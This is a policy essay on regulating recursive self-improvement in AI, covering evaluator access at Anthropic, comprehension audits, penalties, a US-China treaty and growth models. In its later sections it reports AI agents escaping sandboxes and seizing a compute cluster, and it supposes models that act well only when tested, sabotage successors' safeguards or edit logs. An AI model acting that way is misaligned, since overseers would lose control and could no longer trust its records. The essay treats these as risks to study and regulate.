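METR's November report on how fast Anthropic is improving its models was produced under an earlier arrangement, as McCandlish pointed out in the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. That arrangement let Anthropic remove any information that was not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays METR's admission that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. On paper,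 the new terms let Anthropic remove less, but they might not have saved much of the missing evidence if Anthropic reads "model architecture" broadly.

Even so, outsiders with access have already corrected the public account. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but a regulator with a limit set at two would have wanted to know how close the company was.

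Staffing is a more serious weakness. The November report took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams with decades of established procedure, and that six people will spend most of their time just keeping up. Six people cannot read the work of about 30,000 agents, but they could check a 60-day ban on one model if the software blocked forbidden jobs and the inspectors concentrated on the exceptions.

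In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi thinks the companies have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect. METR takes no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, but it needs the company's continued permission for access and has no power to stop anything.

### Inspectors, auditors and informers

Government inspectors would not need a company's invitation, and they could demand documents and question staff, including about the trade secrets that Anthropic kept out of METR's published report. But they are short of money. The podcast ChinaTalk puts funding for CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, at $10 million. At the prices OpenAI reported in September, that would cover about 1,400 days of agent use by one of OpenAI's heaviest users. The podcast also refers to METR's "monopoly on trust".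 If one small organisation evaluates every company, all the evaluations will have the same blind spots, so the government would have reason to build its own staff even if METR does good work.

Accredited auditors could provide more inspectors. In financial accounting, however, the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. To reduce this problem, a regulator could assign auditors, charge all companies a common fee and withdraw accreditation from audit firms that miss obvious violations.

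A company that kept two sets of records might fool all of these people, but it would have to involve its own staff. A reporter, not an inspector, revealed the unapproved insulin experiment of 1977. California protects employees of AI companies who report a catastrophic danger, but someone who sees the banned model running experiments on day 20 may have trouble describing that as one. A law with a waiting period should therefore protect anyone who reports a breach. It could also pay them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by giving whistleblowers 10 to 30% of what it collects in cases above $1 million. Payment might matter to employees whose savings are in the company's shares.

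### Comprehension audits

Complete records could still describe work that nobody at the company understood. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes a test of understanding modelled on the oral defence of a thesis. Auditors pick a piece of finished work, such as a change to the training recipe, and study the code and results without telling the people responsible. They call a meeting at short notice, so that the staff have no time to prepare. For up to about ninety minutes, the staff explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer questions.

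At least one person present must understand each important aspect. The staff must know the design, the code and the process thoroughly, and be reasonably familiar with the findings. They do not have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can. That limit is sensible, but it means the exam omits much of what people most want to know about a dangerous model.

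If the team fails, the company must stop releasing or internally using anything that depends on the work until the team has filled the gap. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its authority to release. The company may not punish individuals, because frightened staff would hide what they don't know.

The number of audits depends on how common the problem is. If a fraction f of all the work would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in n random audits is

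1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits every three months would almost certainly expose a company whose staff no longer understood a quarter of its work. They would quite likely miss a single badly understood project, so auditors would have to look for that by following warning signs such as missing documentation.

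There is some evidence that people are paying less attention to code. The paper quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. It also analyses public projects from 224 organisations on GitHub. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate for code with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. This is roughly what would happen if reviewers wrote as many comments as before about nearly three times as much code. Less attention per line may not mean less understanding, since AI can fix the small mistakes that reviewers used to point out. Public projects may also differ a lot from projects inside a frontier company.

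No company has tried a comprehension audit, so nobody knows how often competent teams would fail or how consistently auditors would grade them. The audits also cannot find secret projects, although the authors think large ones would be detectable through a company's control of its computing power. The audits would be a useful supplement to the 60-day ban, because a team that cannot explain how a piece of code came about probably cannot say which model wrote it either.

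### Four minimum safeguards

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends four safeguards, the first of which is also human understanding. The paper grew out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. By the time AI agents do most of a company's research, the company should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its systems, and be able to detect agents that misuse its computing power, for example by starting their own training runs. By the time AI could rapidly improve itself to catastrophic capabilities, the company should also be telling its government promptly about new dangers and protecting its software against theft, including by the AI systems themselves.

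The paper sets the earlier threshold at the point where a company would lose more by giving up its AI agents than by dismissing half its engineers and researchers. Anthropic would be past this threshold if Kwa's contested estimate is right that agents had more than doubled its average researcher's output. Output would then fall by more than half without the agents, but by about half at most without half the staff. The later threshold would be reached when AI could kill tens of millions of people within about a year, with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills and less than 100 times the computing power of a frontier training run.

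Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as aids to communication, not triggers, and none of the four safeguards slows research down. But they add a requirement that the 60-day ban needs, which is that oversight must withstand the agents as well as the managers, unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy. An access log is of little use if the AI systems doing the research can edit it. Clymer and colleagues estimated in April 2025 that most safety practices would need more than two years of preparation, so even starting promptly would barely leave enough time.

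### Which penalties would work

Fines are easy to impose, but companies can easily treat them as a business expense. At the AI Kill Switch Act's rate of $20 million a day, a company that broke the ban for all 60 days would be fined $1.2 billion. If inspectors caught one such violation in ten, the expected fine would be $120 million, less than a day's revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

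Suspension can take away what the company gained. A regulator could bar the company from using the new model in research for much longer than 60 days, and make it retrain any successor that had drawn on forbidden work. The Federal Trade Commission has set a precedent by making companies delete models built on improperly obtained data, as it did with the photo app Everalbum in 2021. But a regulator would need the legal power to order a suspension. According to Tech Trenches, under the draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in October, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model. It would have to show an imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Breaking the waiting period without causing an accident would fall far short of that threshold.

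Criminal liability falls on people who would receive none of the company's profits from cheating, or too little to justify risking prison. It works badly for vague offences. A jury would struggle, for example, to decide whether repairing crash-prone code was capabilities research. Lying to an inspector or deleting a log is much easier to prove, and knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is already punishable by up to five years in prison.

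Loss of computing power is the most drastic penalty, because no company can train or run a frontier model without chips. A cloud provider can cut off a customer within hours, and chips with built-in locks would stop when their licence ran out. However, the same chips serve the company's customers, including hospitals and banks, so a regulator would hesitate to switch them all off. A threat to withdraw only the computing power used for research would be more credible, if the chips or the provider could separate research from customer use.

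None of these penalties deters a company confident of staying hidden. For secret work, the most useful penalty is probably criminal liability for false records, combined with protection and rewards for informers. A large secret project needs dozens of people to keep quiet, and each would know that the first to talk might get a reward and the last might go to prison. A small team with a legitimate reason to run the new model would be much harder to catch. Suspension and loss of computing power would still matter once somebody had found the secret work.

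### Agreement with China

An American ban would not bind a Chinese developer or give inspectors the right to enter its offices. In September, Khanna called for an enforceable treaty between the two countries to ban AI that trains itself without people, according to the Indian news agency IANS. He wants American and Chinese technologists to work out common safeguards, with monitoring of the leading laboratories. He argues that China has its own reason to agree, since a closed society has more to fear from AI that escapes control. Trump and Xi had just agreed to begin a dialogue on AI risks, which Khanna considered a useful first step, but a dialogue alone gives nobody the right to inspect a laboratory's logs.

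Khanna's ban would cover only full RSI, which he says is not yet possible. Inspectors would have to confirm that people were still genuinely directing research in both countries, which is hard even inside a company that cooperates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the successor to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, would restrict more but rely on things that are easier to count. Under its draft agreement of November 2025, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs and verify the cap by tracking chips and checking their use. The coalition would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, for instance by reducing the computing power that training needs. The drafters admit that better methods could undermine the cap and that governments did not yet have the will to sign. Each government would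 also have to admit foreign inspectors, as with IAEA inspections.

### When a rival faces the same choice

Whether such a treaty would need penalties depends on what each side gains by cheating. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) analyses this as a game between two players who each decide whether to start RSI. A player who starts gains 1, but each RSI process does expected damage r to both players. A player who starts alone therefore gets 1 − r, and the rival gets −r. If both start and the damage adds up, each gets 1 − 2r. With r = 3/4, the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first.

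| | Rival starts | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | −1/2, −1/2 | 1/4, −3/4 |
| **Hold back** | −3/4, 1/4 | 0, 0 |

Each player does better by starting, whatever the rival does. If the rival starts, starting gives −1/2 and holding back gives −3/4. If the rival holds back, starting gives 1/4 and holding back gives 0. Both players therefore start and get −1/2, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both held back. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it arises whenever r is between 1/2 and 1. If r is below 1/2, both players do better when both start than when both hold back. If r is above 1, starting hurts the player who does it, so neither needs a treaty to hold back.

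In the table, starting is always worth 1/4 more than holding back, so a treaty would remove the incentive to start if its expected penalty were more than 1/4. If inspectors had an even chance of catching a violation, the penalty would have to be more than half of what RSI was worth to the violator. Other countries would also have to impose it before the violator became too strong to punish, and Shulman and Armstrong doubted that those countries could.

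The second player to start may not add to the damage, though. Conitzer imagines two neighbours who both like candles and live in a house that might be extremely flammable. If it is, one candle is enough to burn it down, so a second adds no danger. With r = 3/2, a player who starts gets −1/2 whatever the rival does. A player who holds back gets 0 if the rival also holds back and −3/2 if the rival starts. Neither wants to start alone, but each will start if the other is going to anyway. People often defend the AI race this way.

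In this version of the game, if a player thinks the rival will start with probability q, holding back is worth −(3/2)q on average. That is worse than the −1/2 from starting only when q is above one third. Inspections that kept each side's estimate of q below one third would therefore be enough to make holding back the better choice, even if the treaty contained no penalties.

Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two versions, and he warns that nobody understands the risks of RSI well enough to put a number on them. Real companies also automate a little more each month rather than making a single decision to start, although a clearly defined red line could create such a decision. A treaty is hardest when the two governments disagree about r. A government that puts it at 1/4 will want to start in either version of the game, whatever its rival does, and will regard inspections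 as an obstacle. Even people who worry about RSI imagine very different dangers. At a safety event in October 2026, Conitzer joined a group that tried to list the conditions under which RSI should go ahead. Its suggestions ranged from fixing computer security weaknesses to making sure that the resulting AI would not send out space probes and take over most of the universe.

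## Does the time for effective regulation run out?

People who want early rules for recursive self-improvement (RSI) often warn that the regulatory window is closing. They may mean that rules become harder to adopt, that rules become harder to enforce, that governments act too slowly to matter, or that nobody can impose a rule once AI systems can resist it. Each claim needs its own evidence because any one of them could be true without the others.

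### Adopting a rule

Collingridge expected a technology to become harder to control as people came to depend on it, and AI companies gain customers, money and influence every year. But in 2026, several American politicians became more willing to restrict AI while the industry grew. The Hugging Face attack sped up work on new bills, and even Anthropic came to want a compulsory waiting period. Local opposition had a more immediate effect, ending at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of the year, according to a count cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

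None of the bills on frontier AI had passed by December, so it is too early to say that rules have become easier to adopt. But the chance to adopt them seems to come and go with events rather than shrink steadily. Congress lost its chance to pass a law on recombinant DNA partly because scientists found the danger smaller than they had feared, which also made a law less necessary.

A bigger worry may be that governments will adopt bad rules when they get a chance. Fist and Khan of IFP, the Washington think tank, expect that serious risks from automated research would put pressure on politicians to enact "ill-thought-out or even draconian policies". Their example is a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also hold back unrelated uses of AI. A rushed law can also be too narrow, like the 1996 pathogen law, which covered transfers but not possession.

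### How efficiency wears down a threshold

The claim that rules become harder to enforce is most convincing for compute thresholds. As algorithmic efficiency improves, developers need less computing power to reach the same capability. Suppose efficiency improves g-fold every year. A capability that takes 10^25 operations today, which is the EU's threshold, will after t years take

10^25 ÷ g^t

The table applies this formula to two years. Its last column gives the number of chips needed to finish the training in 29 days, which is how long 10,000 chips take to perform 10^25 operations at the speed assumed earlier.

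| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after two years | Chips needed for 29 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 4.4 × 10^24 | 4,400 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1,100 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^23 | 280 |
| 10-fold | 10^23 | 100 |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^21 | 3 |

It is very uncertain which row applies. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly efficiency gains that range from 1.5-fold, for the first stage of training in small models, to 10-fold, for all improvements together. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of the first stage of training. The sixfold figure is slightly above the fast end of an Epoch AI estimate that efficiency doubles every 5 to 14 months.

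The sixtyfold rate in the last row describes a possible future, and nobody has measured it. It corresponds to a doubling about every two months. This is close to a guess by Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, that efficiency might double every month or two once AI does all AI research. The other rows fall within or near the range of past estimates.

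Researchers cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually take the growth in capability and subtract what extra computing power explains. This has become harder since 2024 because outsiders no longer know how much computing power the leading models used. Efficiency gains also seem to have been greater for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only developers with enough computing power to exploit it. Somebody with three chips would then get little from methods that work well on 10,000, and the threshold would erode more slowly than the table suggests.

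A fixed threshold would still cover the leading companies for some time, because the computing power used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year. It would miss models from smaller developers catching up with today's frontier. That matters a great deal for a rule against help with biological weapons, but less for a rule on RSI, which mainly concerns the leaders. But if software progress became very fast, the leaders could also make their models much more capable without using more computing power. Eth and Davidson therefore want governments to monitor companies' research progress and test their most powerful internal models.

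A regulator could lower the threshold every year to keep up. At a threefold gain, it would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds each time, which is manageable for a few years. At a sixtyfold gain, the threshold would soon fall below 10^22 operations, the size of one small experiment in the earlier example, and the rule would cover a huge number of harmless projects. Inspections of a few named companies don't have this problem, and they may become easier as outside evaluators gain experience and new chips have built-in tracking.

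### Lawmaking and a four-month doubling

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act 12 months after Hiroshima, and the NIH issued its Guidelines 16 months after Asilomar. Researchers often measure AI progress by task length, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In its June essay, Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months. At that rate, task length grows 8-fold in 12 months and 16-fold in 16 months, so two-hour tasks would become 16-hour tasks and 32-hour tasks, respectively. Fist and Khan use a doubling time of seven months, which gives roughly 3-fold and 5-fold growth.

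The comparison looks worse when lawmaking is slower. The American rules on possessing pathogens took about 40 months from the anthrax letters, long enough for task length to grow 1,000-fold at the faster rate. The IAEA's Additional Protocol took six years, in which a two-hour task would become about 250 years of full-time work. Extending a trend that far is risky, so the last figure is weak evidence about AI in 2032.

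Task length is also a poor measure of danger, or even of ability. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that measured task length could become infinite if a model were perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. The model might still be unable to learn from experience as people do, or to solve much harder problems. A 16-fold increase in task length also does not make a law 16 times as outdated. A duty to wait 60 days before using a new model in research applies however capable the model is, whereas a rule that names a test score can be out of date before it takes effect.

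The historical delays are also misleading because the US government already held the country's plutonium before the 1946 Act, and the NIH had interim rules before it issued the Guidelines. AI has only partial equivalents, such as the companies' own frameworks. However, the comparison stops when a law passes, and enforcement often starts much later. The EU, for example, had to wait about two years before it could fine developers of general-purpose models, which is enough time for six doublings at the four-month rate, or 64-fold growth.

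Fist and Khan cite a simple METR forecast in which AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. If that is right, a legislature that starts now has time for even a slow law. It has much less time if advances in AI begin to speed up further advances.

### When research would speed itself up

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the stock of chips stayed the same. Models could still become more capable through better software, which includes algorithms, training data and tools. Better models would be better researchers, but each improvement would be harder to find than the last.

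They compare the two forces with a number, r, which is how many times software capability doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If r is above 1, progress speeds up. Each doubling of capability requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one, but the AI researchers have become twice as productive. The time each doubling takes, compared with the one before, is therefore

2^(1/r) ÷ 2

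The table assumes, as Eth and Davidson do for illustration, that the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | First four doublings, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 30, 40, 54, 73 |
| 1 | The same | 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 30, 25, 20, 17 |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 30, 19, 12, 8 |

If r stayed at 3, any number of doublings would fit into 81 days, less than one 90-day waiting period. In reality r would fall as the software approached its limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

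The estimates of r come from fields with good records. For image recognition, the central estimate is 1.4, with a likely range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimate is 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software as a whole is 1 to 4, partly because the efficiency figures leave out other improvements. They lower this range to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips, because past researchers had more computing power for their experiments every year.

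That range includes values above and below 1, so the data cannot settle the question. Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software-driven explosion at 30 to 60% if AI has already automated all the research and nobody intervenes. Even with r = 0.7, capability would grow about 30-fold in the first year, perhaps comparable to recent growth from software and hardware combined. Progress would therefore continue even if a government froze the supply of chips at that point.

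### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, tried to measure the feedback while people still do much of the research. They multiply three quantities: how much efficiency improves when research effort grows, how much capability improves when efficiency grows, and how much research effort grows when models become more capable. If the product is above 1, progress sustains its own acceleration.

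They use 1 for the first quantity, because efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the second, based on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests. The third must then be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research more than about 15% more productive.

The actual gain appears to be about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, and the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09. The authors think the fourfold figure is too high. If they are right, the feedback is even weaker.

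This is decent evidence that progress was not yet accelerating on its own, but the margin is small. If the first quantity were 2, the top of Eth and Davidson's range for a fixed stock of chips, the requirement would drop to about 8% and the reported gain would meet it. The 9% is also an average, and if the whole gain had come in the last eight points, it would have been 19% per point. Users of Anthropic's best internal model have since claimed a 12-fold gain. Cunningham and colleagues expect the feedback to strengthen and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

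Computing power may be the main obstacle. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development computing power for final training runs, and most of the rest for experiments. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips would wait much of the time for results. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power experiments need, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. Nobody yet knows how far extra researchers can replace extra chips, because the one attempt to measure this that Cunningham and colleagues cite was inconclusive.

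In August 2025, forecasters also thought it unlikely that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Experts gave this a median 20% chance, and people with strong forecasting records gave it 8%.

### Time around the loop

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks models like Eth and Davidson's leave out a basic constraint, which is that an AI system has to finish one round of improvement before its successor can start the next. He calls the length of a round the generation time. If it stays at two months, there are six rounds a year, so capability cannot grow without limit within a year, however large each improvement is. Growth without limit would require generation times to shrink rapidly towards zero.

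Ord thinks that very unlikely, because training and testing take time. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as machines replaced people in the loop, then settle at a fast but steady rate, and eventually level off. The podcaster Wiblin, in his summary of a July 2026 interview, says Ord thinks RSI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

Amodei's waiting period would set a legal minimum for the generation time, at least for improvements that need the newest model. By Ord's argument, this would rule out the most extreme kind of growth, though shorter loops that used older models could continue. It would not make progress safe, since, as Ord notes, a steady tenfold speedup would produce a decade of progress every year without any explosion. He suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, which a regulator could check against training records.

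His least comforting result is that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion in growth, because that depends on the whole future course of the curve. This makes Cunningham and colleagues' 9% less reassuring, and it means lawmakers should not wait for proof.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion by treating improvement like an infection. His reproduction number is

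R = (gain × share that gets through) ÷ added difficulty

Suppose a small advance in capability makes research potentially 3% more productive, half of that gain remains after testing and retraining, and the advance makes further research 1% harder. R is then 3 × 0.5 ÷ 1, or 1.5. When R is above 1, small gains grow from one round to the next. If R is barely above 1, they grow slowly, so the process could start before anyone noticed faster progress. It could also end on its own as research became harder.

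In Burtsev's basic model, more chips or staff speed up progress without changing R. Human review can change R because it affects how much of the gain gets through. If that is right, a rule requiring real human review might keep R below 1, while a limit on computing power would mostly slow progress. Burtsev also shows that several companies could each stay below 1 but exceed it together by sharing improvements, which inspecting each company separately would miss. The model needs much better data before anyone uses it to set policy, since the time from human-level AI to something far beyond it ranges from 72 years to less than six months, depending on the assumed strength of the feedback.

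### Systems that could resist

The claim that AI systems will become able to resist regulation has the least evidence behind it, but would have the most serious consequences if true. No AI system is known to have stopped a government from regulating it. In the Hugging Face attack, as Fist and Khan describe it, OpenAI's agents shared software exploits, escaped their isolated environments and took control of one of the company's computing clusters. People were still able to contain the agents and pause training.

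Resistance by an AI system might be harder to detect than an attack. A model that recognised when it was being tested could behave well in tests while weakening its successor's safeguards. Ord warns that a single badly aligned system could corrupt all those that follow. Inspectors might then find complete records and good test results at a company that had already lost control of its AI.

A company could also use AI to resist regulators. Fist and Khan worry that a developer whose internal models are far ahead of anything the public can use could gain a large advantage in cyberattacks or persuasion. They compare this to the United Fruit Company, which successfully lobbied for a coup in Guatemala, but admit that the concern is still speculative for AI.

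Of the four claims, only this one describes a loss that might be permanent. A government can lower a threshold that has become too high or pass a law late, but it may not get a second chance if it cannot switch a system off. Waiting for proof is also unsafe. The claim is a good reason to set up independent records, secure chips and tested shutdown procedures early, but it is much less useful for deciding how much automated research to allow in the meantime.

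### What waiting could gain

Waiting has advantages. The NIH relaxed its DNA rules once biologists understood the risks better, and some AI rules may also turn out to be unnecessary. An early rule can also aim at the wrong thing, as Hibbard's rule about human happiness did. The EU's 2024 threshold has a similar weakness. It is based on training compute, but OpenAI has since reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

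But a government that waits two years without asking AI companies for data may learn little more than it knows now. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share of research budgets that AI companies spend on running models. They also want to know how fast efficiency is improving inside the companies and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The companies could measure all of this.

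Accidents also create political openings, as the anthrax letters and the Hugging Face attack did. Relying on these openings works only if the early accidents are small and leave time to react. Ord thinks RSI could make each new model so much more powerful than the last that society never gets to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems.

### Four positions on when to act

Representative Ro Khanna wants to ban full RSI before it exists. A ban would probably disrupt the least then, because no company would have to withdraw a product and no customers would depend on one. But it is hard to define something nobody has seen. Full RSI would be easier to define once it exists, but by then it might be too late for a ban to work.

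Dean Ball, a signatory of "Pacing the Frontier", favours transparency now but no standards yet. This makes sense while researchers cannot say whether r is above 1, and it would produce the data that every other position needs. However, a transparency law provides no limit to apply when the reports reveal a problem. If lawmakers then took another 12 months to set one, task length could grow 8-fold in that time.

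Fist and Khan would use that time to make a slowdown possible. They want governments to train staff, develop ways of verifying what AI companies do, and prepare for cooperation with other countries, all of which would be useful even if the risks turned out to be small. If a slowdown became necessary, it would apply only to the most dangerous kinds of automated research, with incentives to move people and chips into safety work and practical uses of AI. The thresholds would rest on "rigorous analysis", which may be hard to provide if Ord is right about the limits of measurement. Somebody would also have to decide to slow down. As a reader objected, their goal of extending America's lead could encourage the research they might later want to slow.

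Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, favors adopting provisional rules and revising them. The NIH did this well, but its Guidelines were conditions on grants, which are easier to change than a statute, and it mostly loosened them. AI companies have also loosened their own frameworks, for competitive reasons and without showing that the danger was smaller. A law could guard against unjustified loosening by requiring published evidence for every change. It could also let an agency adjust the numbers, as the EU does with its compute threshold, so that changing a waiting period from 60 days to 90 would not take another act of Congress.
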